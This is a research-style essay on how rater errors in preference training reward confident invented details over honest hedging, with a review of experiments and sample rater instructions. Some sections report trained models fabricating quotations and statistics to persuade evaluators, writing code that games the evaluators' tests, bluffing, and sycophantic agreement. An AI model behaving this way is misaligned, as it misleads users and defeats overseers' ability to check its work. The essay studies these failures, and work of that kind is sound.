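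The researchers then tested the effect on longer texts. An automated fact-checker scored biographies and plot summaries, adding 2 for each true claim and deducting 3 for each false one, and the researchers trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to predict these scores. The first reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which could supply facts that Llama 2 couldn't, and it greatly overestimated the scores of texts on unfamiliar subjects. The second was trained on texts by Llama 2 itself, which were more often false on the subjects unfamiliar to the reward model, and it did not overestimate their scores. In biographies, 53 per cent of the claims were true for policies trained with the first reward model and 64 per cent for those trained with the second. In plot summaries, the figures were 54 and 80 per cent.

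Both sets of labels came from the same fact-checker, so carelessness in labelling can't explain the difference. Gaps in the reward models' factual knowledge could explain it, but the second model was also trained on text more like the policy's own, which may have made its scores more accurate in other ways. Even the weaker reward model improved on the policies' starting points of 47 per cent for biographies and 45 per cent for plots, which suggests that accurate labels help even when the reward model can't verify many of the facts.

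### Why more labels from the same raters don't help

In the main example, S's measured win rate would usually fall within about 9 percentage points of 65.9 per cent after 100 comparisons, and within about 1 point after 10,000. The larger sample only makes it more certain that the reward model will learn to favour S.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, which together remove random error, the raters' bias still passes into the reward. In their experiments with public reward models, agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the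 others. This supports using the difference in average reward to predict which way behaviour will move, although the test selected among answers without retraining the model and didn't involve hedging.

Having several raters vote on each pair can make the bias worse. Suppose five raters independently judge each comparison in the main example and the developer keeps only the majority choice. S's win rate rises from 66 to 77 per cent, and its reward gap nearly doubles, from 0.66 to 1.21, because the one rater in five who notices the false name is usually outvoted. At least one of the five would notice the error 67 per cent of the time, so if they shared what they had noticed before voting, the detection rate would exceed the 55 per cent threshold. The 67 per cent figure is optimistic, because raters tend to miss the same errors.

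### How far to trust the calculation

The formula treats S as making one claim, but S gives a name and a full date. If each claim is equally likely to be false and raters check each one independently, every extra invented detail makes S less likely to win. In the main example, S wins 66 per cent of the time with one uncertain detail, 58 per cent with two, 51 per cent with three and 46 per cent with four. These figures assume that extra details don't make S more attractive to raters who miss the errors, which is doubtful given how often raters prefer longer answers.

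The assumption that each error is caught independently is also doubtful. A 20 per cent detection rate could mean that every rater catches a fifth of the errors, or that a fifth of the raters check everything and the rest check nothing. In the second case, most raters never check, so S still wins about 62 per cent of the time however many details it invents.

Some inventions are also easier to catch than others. A reward model may learn to penalise absurd claims but not plausible ones. The policy would then get the most reward from inventions that raters never catch. S wins the full 75 per cent of comparisons when it contains such an invention, and with β at 0.1 the optimum multiplies S's odds by about 59,000. A developer should therefore calculate the threshold separately for each kind of error.

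The largest multipliers depend most on the policy reaching the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how well a simple comparison of expected rewards predicts the result of reinforcement learning. In their main task, a small language model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. It could bluff by claiming that the statement followed even when it didn't, which earned a guaranteed reward. The honest answer earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the model's working. In all seven conditions, including two with computer code and one with school mathematics, no run ended in bluffing when the honest answer had the higher expected reward at the start.

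Just below the break-even point, comparing expected rewards was a less reliable guide to how models would behave. In one set of runs, the expected reward for an honest answer was 95 per cent of the reward for bluffing at the start, yet all four models recovered from an early fall in honesty and ended up honest on 68 to 85 per cent of the relevant problems. Their working became correct more often during training, which raised the reward for honesty. Four other models started with the same average reward, but it was given at random, so better working did not raise it, and all four ended up bluffing.

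Training a policy on preferences can shift the balance in the same way, because it can change both q and d. If the policy's guesses become more accurate, more of the reward for S is justified. But training can also make its inventions more plausible, which lowers d and raises the reward for S without making S correct more often.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that wrongly assumes fluency and truth are opposite ends of one scale, so it treats evidence that one is rewarded as evidence that the other is not. They prove that truthful answers are this learner's only stable behaviour if they win approval more than half the time and fluent false answers win it less than half the time. For a learner without this assumption, truthful answers only need to win approval more often than fluent false ones. It is unclear whether real policies behave like the mistaken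 learner. If they do, raising the detection rate until truthful answers win approval slightly more often might not be enough to stop them inventing details.

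## What models trained on these preferences do

If the calculation is right, preference training should make a model's answers longer and more specific, with many of the added details false when the model writes about things it doesn't know. Training may also make the errors harder to notice. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately, and several of the most informative experiments used models that are now old.

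### How much of the reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains open-ended questions with human judgements of the answers, Stack contains technical questions with upvotes as labels, and RLCD contains conversations with synthetic labels. For each set, they trained a reward model and then a policy, and compared the policy's answers with those of the model it started from.

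To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped the answers into 20-token length bands and compared the old and new answers within each band. If the policy had only learned to write more, its new answers would score no higher than old ones of the same length.

| Preference data | Average length before training | Average length after | Share of the reward gain left at equal length |
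|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |

The figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, so that the old and new lengths overlapped more, the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15 per cent. Most of the gain still came from length. The method also counts gains from anything that tends to accompany length, including useful information, as gains from length.

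The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. It gave the highest score to answers of a chosen length (156 tokens for WebGPT) and lower scores the further an answer was from that length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the policy trained on the length formula did better than the one trained on the reward model by one percentage point.

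Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length. So training for length had also changed what the answers said. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive text, but they didn't measure whether the descriptions were true.

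These shares are out of date. The scores of the 2023 reward models correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. In Fein and colleagues' later test, which compared 64 answers to each prompt, the average correlation was 0.10. The two tests used different prompts, but a policy trained on a newer reward model probably has much less to gain from length alone.

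### What the extra text contains

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the factual accuracy of Llama 2 70B at each stage of fine-tuning and preference training. They had the model write biographies of 183 people at each stage. An automatic checker called FActScore then split each biography into small claims and calculated what percentage were correct.

| Stage | Score | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
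|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, shown five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human-written answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Then trained on helpfulness preferences | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Or trained on factual preferences instead | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Or trained on both | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |

The score fell most during fine-tuning, before the model had seen any preference pairs. Helpfulness training lowered it by only another 2.4 points, but biographies became about 22 per cent longer. They gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, so about 70 per cent of the net increase in claims was false.

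The fine-tuned model, not human raters, scored the answers for helpfulness, and the researchers built the preference pairs from its scores. The experiment is therefore evidence about rewarding general helpfulness, but it can't show how much crowd workers' mistakes would add.

The third and fourth rows give the most useful comparison. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned model and used direct preference optimisation, but training on the helpfulness pairs led to 35.0 wrong claims per biography, compared with 23.9 for the factual pairs. However, the policy trained on factual pairs also made fewer correct claims, and on general tasks a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to the helpfulness-trained policy's only 40.8 per cent of the time. Training on both kinds of pair raised that figure to 51.7 per cent and removed some of the false claims.

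Helpfulness training didn't lower accuracy everywhere. On one set of general factual questions, the score rose from 38.6 to 41.6. On another it fell from 54.4 to 52.9, although the average answer gained 6.9 correct claims and only one incorrect claim. Accuracy fell most on biographies, and Lin and colleagues give an example that suggests why. All their models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a frequently mentioned name. The helpfulness-trained policy also wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a much rarer name, but it contained many errors, while the fine-tuned model and the factuality-trained policy wrote shorter biographies of her. This fits the calculation, in which extra detail does little harm when q is high.

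### When the preferred answer is true but the model can't know it

A smaller experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on the hope that accurate labels will be enough. The researchers had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents. It scored 55.4 with the documents and 39.1 without them. They then paired the biographies and always labelled the one written with documents as preferred, so the labels favoured accuracy on average.

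Training on these pairs lowered the model's score from 35.7, where it stood after fine-tuning, to 23.5, and the average biography contained 34.9 wrong claims. When the researchers instead used FActScore to choose between answers the model had written from its own knowledge, the score rose from 37.9 to 41.6.

The model had learned to write as if it had documents in front of it, but it no longer had them. The same could happen with the library question. Preferring T to S rewards naming Edith Marlowe, but a model with no information about her may learn only that good answers name an architect. Kang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained reward models on text from GPT-3.5, which had more knowledge than Llama 2. A developer who collects better answers from outside the policy therefore has to ask whether the policy could have had the information in them. If it couldn't, H is the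 better answer to reward.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age, though, because every model has less knowledge than its teachers on some subjects.

### Whether training makes errors harder to notice

The calculation used a fixed detection rate, with the caveat that training could lower it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose correct answers they already knew. In the first, a policy based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program.

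For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from Arena votes and another on a reward model that imitated human verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

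Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage available, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had written an answer before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | All verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
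| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The last column counts only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people rejected fell from 53 to 30 per cent. People guessing at random would have rejected half, so the arguments were persuading people that false answers were correct.

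Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier. Depending on the set-up, between 71 and 90 per cent of them made more mistakes after the policy was trained, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

The policies had learned different tricks for the two tasks. On the reading task, the model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the invented evidence supported the answer better. In one case, the model added made-up quotations full of statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator agreed because the statement and the statistics supported the same answer. On the programming task, the trained policy wrote tangled code that passed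 the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set.

A developer's detection test can go out of date during training. In the main example, raters had to catch 55 per cent of false specifics to stop S from scoring higher than H, so raters who caught 59 per cent would pass. If training then lowered their detection rate to 35 per cent, as it did the rejection rate in the second row, S would win about 59 per cent of comparisons. The expert-labelled test should therefore include answers from both the starting model and the trained policy.

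### The dispute over the reward set-up

Researchers who tried to build on this work later re-ran its code and published a critique. They found that passages in the reading task were cut to 482 tokens during training, less than a tenth of their average length. In most cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. During training, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage.

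The policy's behaviour matched this diagnosis. The starting model chose answer B 88.5 per cent of the time, and the policies that the critics trained with the original code settled on a single letter for about 98 per cent of questions. Because a policy could not be right more often, it could raise its reward only by improving its arguments.

The critics then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to about 70 per cent during training. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the missing text was only part of the explanation.

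The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies can't afford to avoid it. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answered that the paper mentions neither restriction and presents its set-up as ordinary practice.

The critics are right that an experiment in which the policy isn't given the evidence doesn't show that standard training fails to improve correctness, and that the size of the effect can't be carried over to a well-built system. But they tested only one of the three set-ups with corrected training, and they didn't repeat any of the human evaluations. The fault was milder in the programming task, where about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut short.

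The narrower finding that survives is that a policy that lacked the information to answer, trained by a reward model that couldn't check the answer, became better at convincing people of false answers. This fits the library question rather well. The same thing could happen with Ellerby Cross without any truncation, because neither the policy nor the reward model has seen the archive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in a control run, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiment couldn't show a policy giving up hedges, because the policy had to pick one of two answers and would have earned no credit for saying it wasn't sure.

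### Models before and after training

Comparing a released model with its pre-trained version takes fewer resources than running an experiment and can cover newer models, but it provides weaker evidence. Between the two versions, the developer has usually fine-tuned the model on examples, trained it on preferences, added reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and introduced a chat format. Any of these changes could have affected how the model handles uncertainty.

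In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the pre-trained and released versions of five models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as near-certain when the model gave its words an average probability of at least 0.95. The pre-trained versions each produced between 38 and 104 near-certain wrong answers, while the released versions each produced between 560 and 2,061.

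The released models also gave more near-certain answers that were right, so the raw counts of wrong ones exaggerate the problem. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. It was about 3 to 4 per cent for the pre-trained models, which is good calibration at that level, and about 11 to 26 per cent for the released ones. Overall accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower for the released model in every pair.

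The exact ratios are less reliable. For Qwen3-8B, near-certain errors rise 35-fold in one of the paper's tables and 10-fold in another. Chat formatting explains some of the increase, but without that formatting, the three released models tested still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as their pre-trained versions.

A separate test on Mistral-7B gives better evidence that preference training contributes. Huang and colleagues ran direct preference optimisation twice, once in its usual form and once with a limit on how far training could push the chosen and rejected answers apart. The limit cut the number of wrong answers given near-certain probability by up to 35 per cent. However, a model can also give near-certain probability to a hedged answer, such as "I think it was Whitlock". The formula for the optimal policy also predicts some of this concentration of probability, for both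 true and false answers.

The sharpening could still make errors harder for raters to find. When the researchers drew ten new answers for each near-certain error, the same false name came back for 68 per cent of the errors. Raters comparing two answers often get a warning when the answers differ, but not when both name Whitlock.

Testing a model after each stage of training narrows the possible causes of a change, but can still mislead about what raters prefer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after its preference stage, and that later reinforcement learning didn't undo the change. For 125,000 of the preference pairs, a fixed rule always marked a large Qwen model's answer as chosen and a tiny Qwen model's answer as rejected. Training on those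 pairs alone produced more agreement than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Agreeing with users is a different failing from inventing details, but in either case a model can become less truthful during preference training without any rater having preferred the less truthful answer.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made models significantly more indifferent to the truth across a group of behaviours that includes unverified claims, empty rhetoric and weasel words. This combined result can't show whether models hedge more or less after RLHF, because unverified claims are often too definite and weasel words are too vague.

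### A case where confidence did not rise

The best recent evidence against the prediction comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a current Skywork reward model in four runs. Without a length penalty, the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on quiz questions stayed at their starting levels. The policy became overconfident and less accurate only when a length penalty was added.

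This counts against the idea that biased reward models always produce overconfident policies. In Fein and colleagues' tests, two reward models from the same Skywork family scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones about 95 per cent of the time. The KL penalty was also light (β = 0.02), so the policy could have shifted if doing so earned more reward.

One likely reason is that the starting model, an instruction-tuned release, already said "I'm not sure" so rarely that it could gain little by saying it less. Another possibility is that the gap is smaller for full answers to ordinary prompts than for the one-line answers in Fein and colleagues' test. The experiment used one small model and measured averages, so it could have missed changes on obscure subjects that were offset elsewhere. Still, it was a direct test with a modern reward model, so it deserves more weight than a comparison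 of two released models. Another round of preference training won't necessarily make a model more overconfident.

### How current models word their wrong answers

Whatever the cause, current models usually don't hedge when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* put 142 factual questions to five open models at the end of May 2026, and 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super.

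Only 2.1 per cent of the wrong answers used a strengthener such as "definitely". Another 73.2 per cent fell into a middle category that included both plain statements and ones with mild qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally", so some answers counted as unhedged did express a little doubt. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

The hedges that did appear were somewhat informative, since models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their correct ones. But a reader shown one right and one wrong answer, and judging only by the wording, would identify the wrong one only about 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a success.

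The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which nobody could answer without guessing whom the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3 per cent of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In fewer than 6 per cent of their answers, the models mentioned the missing context or said whom they had assumed the question was about.

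That is close to answer S in the library example, which states a guess as plainly as a known fact. But preference training is only one of several possible explanations. The study tested finished models without comparing them to earlier versions, and it makes no claim about the cause. Exam-style benchmarks could have produced the same behaviour, as Kalai and colleagues argue, and so could fine-tuning on confident human-written answers.

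A developer with access to the training process can separate these explanations by training two policies from the same checkpoint, with the same answers, algorithm and β, and changing only the labels. One policy trains on the raters' original choices and the other on choices corrected by experts. Both then answer questions that the starting model often gets wrong, and the developer counts the correct answers, plain errors, hedged errors and refusals to guess. If the raters' mistakes are responsible, the first policy will make more plain errors than the second. If both make more plain errors than the starting model, by about the same amount, better checking by raters won't fix the problem, and the developer should look at the answers being compared or the training method instead.

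## What fact-checking instructions change

If raters' mistakes are behind a policy's plain errors, the easiest remedy is to tell the raters to check facts. This instruction can change three parts of the win-rate formula. Raters can penalize the errors they notice more heavily, which lowers b, the share of comparisons that S wins when the rater notices an error. They can also check more closely, which raises d, the detection rate. Telling them to look for honesty or humility can also lower a, the share that S wins when they notice nothing wrong, because H then gets credit for its "I'm not sure".

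The table changes one number at a time in the main example, where 30 per cent of guesses are right and raters catch 20 per cent of the false ones.

| Change | S beats H | A true specific beats H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 75% |
| A noticed error always loses (b falls from 10% to 0) | 64.5% | 75% |
| Raters notice twice as many errors (d rises from 20% to 40%) | 56.8% | 75% |
| Raters give more credit for doubt (a falls from 75% to 55%) | 48.7% | 55% |

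Penalising errors more heavily has little effect, because raters notice an error in only 14 per cent of comparisons. Doubling the detection rate has a larger effect, but S still wins most comparisons, and it wins 54 per cent even when both changes are combined. Giving hedges more credit is enough on its own to make S lose, but it also removes most of the reward for knowing the answer, since a true specific claim's lead over the hedge falls from 1.10 to 0.20.

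### Asking for honesty without asking for checks

When Anthropic collected preference data for an early assistant, it told crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest answer, but mostly let them decide what counted as helpful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered with a single click.

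An instruction like this can lower b, but it gives raters no reason to find more errors. Anthropic also selected its regular workers for the quality of their writing and conversations, not for their ability to spot mistakes. The researchers presume the instruction explains why their models became somewhat more honest, but they had no comparison group that worked without it.

Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on this data and tested it on pairs of answers that people had written to represent helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It chose the intended answer 86 per cent of the time, but in three pairs it still confidently preferred an impressive but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance, which is the mistake that matters for the library question. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One answer apologises for not knowing and suggests Google.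 The other claims to have searched a government website and gives several wrong figures, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model strongly preferred the second answer. The researchers point out that people wrote this example, while the reward model had learned only from text written by language models, so it may have been unusually prone to error here.

In a separate task, Anthropic's selected workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two. Anthropic also suggested that they ask for important information and "view factual inaccuracy as harmful", or at least confident inaccuracy. The milder version is closer to rewarding calibration, because it treats a hedged error as less harmful than a plain one. But it too depends on the worker recognising the inaccuracy.

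### Ranking truth against helpfulness

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The detailed rules in the paper come from those evaluations, so they don't describe how OpenAI trained the model.

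Under those rules, raters should mark down false claims and information "with questionable authenticity". They should usually prefer the more truthful answer, but should choose the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

A careful rater could follow these rules and still choose S over H. S answers both parts of the question, and a wrong name for a library's architect is unlikely to harm anyone. If the rater doesn't know that Whitlock is invented, S may seem as truthful as H. The printed rules define truthfulness in some detail but don't require raters to look anything up.

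OpenAI also generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. This keeps some guesses out of the data, but it probably removes many of the obscure questions on which models make up details. The reward model would then score answers to such questions based on what it learned from better-known subjects.

### When raters reward humility

InstructGPT also shows the risk of simply telling raters to favour doubt. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. The answer listed the size and weight of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and other factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break.

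Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning that answers should admit the limits of what is known. They suspect that raters therefore tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. They proposed this to explain examples they had noticed and did not measure the effect. The explanation fits the calculation, because rewarding expressions of doubt lowers *a* whether or not the model knows the answer. It also suggests that the dislike of hedges in preference datasets can change, and that developers can overcorrect for it.

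An answer can hedge and still invent facts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT first said there was no clear answer, then reported that "some experts" believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of false premises in the training prompts. A rater who rewarded the answer for its doubt would also have rewarded the invented experts. An instruction about hedges therefore has to direct raters to the claim that each hedge qualifies.

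### Scoring correctness separately

A developer can ask for a separate correctness score so that an overall rating doesn't hide errors. NVIDIA did this for its HelpSteer2 dataset. Raters first scored each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose between the answers and wrote down their reasons (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

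With these scores, the developer can decide how much a noticed error should count against an answer, instead of leaving that to each rater. The written reasons could also show whether raters who chose an answer like S had considered its accuracy. Neither helps when nobody notices an error, because the false answer still gets a good correctness score.

The extra scores didn't improve the reward model's overall result on RewardBench, a general test. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0, and one trained on all five scores got 92.4. The gap is small, and the five-score model did slightly better on the harder chat questions (85.5 against 84.2). RewardBench wasn't designed to test for invented details, so the result doesn't show that correctness scores are useless for detecting them.

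NVIDIA's method of combining judgements could undo some of the benefit of checking. Three to five raters judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements to keep outliers from distorting the result. Suppose three raters slightly prefer S to H, while a fourth looks up Whitlock, finds nothing and strongly prefers H. This method discards the judgement of the only rater who checked. With only three raters, a disagreement that large would remove the pair from the dataset. These steps raised agreement between raters from 0.489 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If only a minority of raters check facts when instructed to, the developer needs to review their objections before treating them as outliers.

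After their main experiment, Wu and Aji tested whether judges would reach different verdicts on the same kinds of answer if they rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. They defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency. The table shows estimates, based on these ratings, of how often each judge would choose a long answer with errors over a short correct one.

| Errors in the long answer | Question | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
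|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | Which is better? | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| One minor | Which is more accurate? | 59% | 57% | 45% |
| Several minor | Which is better? | 59% | 49% | 65% |
| Several minor | Which is more accurate? | 60% | 51% | 28% |

GPT-4's choices changed a lot when it was asked about accuracy alone. Before, it had sometimes preferred the more detailed answer despite errors it had identified. People's choices changed much less. When judging only accuracy, both the crowd and the experts would still choose the long answer with an invented name or wrong number more often than the short answer with no errors.

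Crowd workers did no better when both answers were short. They rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955, so they would pick the correct one only about 51 per cent of the time. They separated the two types slightly more in their overall ratings, at 970 and 937.

Length also affected the accuracy ratings when there were no errors to find. Two correct answers should be about equally accurate, but the ratings imply that crowd workers would call the longer one more accurate 63 per cent of the time, experts 69 per cent and GPT-4 56 per cent. Some judges may have counted a fuller answer as more accurate, so an instruction should say that leaving something out is not a factual error.

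The comparison between people and GPT-4 isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 was asked each question in a separate query while people answered all three on one screen. A person's view of an answer's helpfulness could therefore have influenced their accuracy score. A developer could avoid this by having different raters score accuracy.

### Supplying the correct answer

Some protocols give raters the correct answer. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a misleading hint. The researchers graded the answers with a program and asked people to audit the results. The auditors, who had at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject, could see a reference answer while they compared two anonymous answers.

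The instructions told raters to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were otherwise tied. Raters could also declare a tie or choose "both bad / cannot judge". HelpSteer2's raters, by contrast, had to prefer one answer unless neither was valid, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences. A forced choice may encourage closer reading, but it also makes raters who can't check a name choose on some other basis.

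The auditors agreed with the program in 94.9 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. But both worked from the same reference answers, and the questions were multiple-choice, numerical or true-or-false. No group judged the answers without the reference, so the audit doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction to put correctness first.

The same instruction could backfire on the library question. A rater with the reference answer can see that S names the wrong architect and H names nobody. If the rater counts both as incorrect, they tie on correctness, and S can then win on length or fluency. If the rater chooses "both bad", the scoring gives each answer half a win, so H gets no advantage for its honesty. Putting correctness first works only if the instruction also states that a false name is worse than a missing one.

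### Whether a checklist changes the overall score

Hosking and colleagues came close to a controlled test of a checking instruction. One group gave the answers only an overall score, while another gave an overall score after marking errors with a checklist that included a request to look facts up.

The checklist group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors marked for almost every type of error. The researchers conclude that looking for particular errors influences the overall judgement, which they call a priming effect. If so, a checklist can make raters give errors more weight.

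The checklist group supplied both the error marks and its own overall scores, which weakens the evidence. A worker who disliked an answer might have marked more errors in it and also scored it lower, which would raise the correlation even if the checklist had no effect. Workers also earned £0.60 a pair with the checklist and £0.30 without it, in line with the extra time the task was expected to take.

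Average scores were nearly the same with and without the checklist. In the first experiment, the largest difference between the groups for any source of answers was 0.13 on the five-point scale. Falcon 40B, whose answers had many marked errors of misrepresentation and irrelevance, averaged 3.79 without the checklist and 3.66 with it. MPT 30B, which had far fewer marked errors, averaged 3.76 without the checklist and 3.77 with it, which moved it ahead of Falcon. This would be expected if the checklist led raters to give errors more weight. In the second experiment, however, the checklist group gave all five models slightly higher average scores.

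The checklist doesn't seem to have produced enough checking either. Workers who were asked to look facts up still caught far fewer than the 55 per cent of errors needed in the main example. They might have caught even fewer without the request, but nobody asked the other group to mark errors, so we can't tell.

Workers also failed to follow a clearer part of the instructions. The researchers told them to judge each criterion separately where possible, and gave the example of a correct but irrelevant answer, which should still pass on factuality. Yet workers marked more factual errors in answers taken from a different prompt.

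A reanalysis could provide better evidence with little extra work. In the second experiment, the researchers checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. If both groups' overall scores were compared with the researchers' labels, the checklist group would no longer benefit from agreeing with its own judgments. The sample is small, but the researchers have released their data.

### An experiment to separate the effects

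None of these studies isolates the effect of a checking instruction. A developer could do so by randomly assigning raters to four groups that judge the same pairs of answers. The first group would receive the ordinary instruction. The second would also be asked to look up every name and date, the third would also be told that a known error should outweigh style and length, and the fourth would receive both additions. All the raters should have the same pay, time limit and web access, so that only the instructions differ.

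The pairs should test for improvement and for side effects:

- **A correct answer and a copy with one planted error** show how often an error decides the choice.
- **A hedge and a false specific** show whether invention still earns more reward.
- **A hedge and a true specific** reveal over-hedging, because the true specific should keep winning.

With the numbers in the main example, a request that doubled the detection rate would lower the false specific's win rate from 62 to 49 per cent. A developer would need about 230 independent judgements in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that difference. A rule that made every noticed error decisive would lower the win rate by only 2 points, and finding that difference would take over 9,000 judgements in each group. Telling raters about the error and measuring b directly would be much easier.

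The developer should also record which claims raters look up. Raters who look up nothing ignored the instruction. Those who search and still choose the false answer either couldn't find the truth or didn't give it enough weight. The test should run over several sessions, since raters may check carefully at first and then stop.

### A sample instruction for the library question

The instruction below tries to avoid the problems in the published examples. Each clause could still go wrong.

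| Clause for raters | Intended effect | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|
| "Before choosing, look up the names, dates, numbers and citations that each answer depends on." | The rater searches for Whitlock as well as for the year. | The rater confirms the decade, which is easy to find, and skips the architect. |
| "A false detail is worse than a missing one." | S loses to H once the rater learns that Marlowe was the architect. | An excellent answer loses because one date is a day out, and the model learns to omit useful details. |
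| "If you can't confirm a detail, mark it 'unconfirmed' and give the answer no credit for it." | Whitlock's name earns nothing if only a paper archive names the architect. | Edith Marlowe's name earns nothing either. |
| "Don't mark an answer down for admitting doubt about something you couldn't confirm." | H isn't penalised for saying that it doesn't know the architect. | A model that does know can hedge at no cost. |
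| "Mark an answer down for doubt that doesn't say what is uncertain, or that concerns something obvious." | "Many factors may have influenced the library's design" loses to H. | The rater finds the opening year in seconds and treats the model's honest doubt about it as evasion. |
| "Use length, tone and layout only to decide between answers that are otherwise equal." | The middle name and exact day don't make S look better. | Raters who can't check much call most pairs equal, so style decides them after all. |

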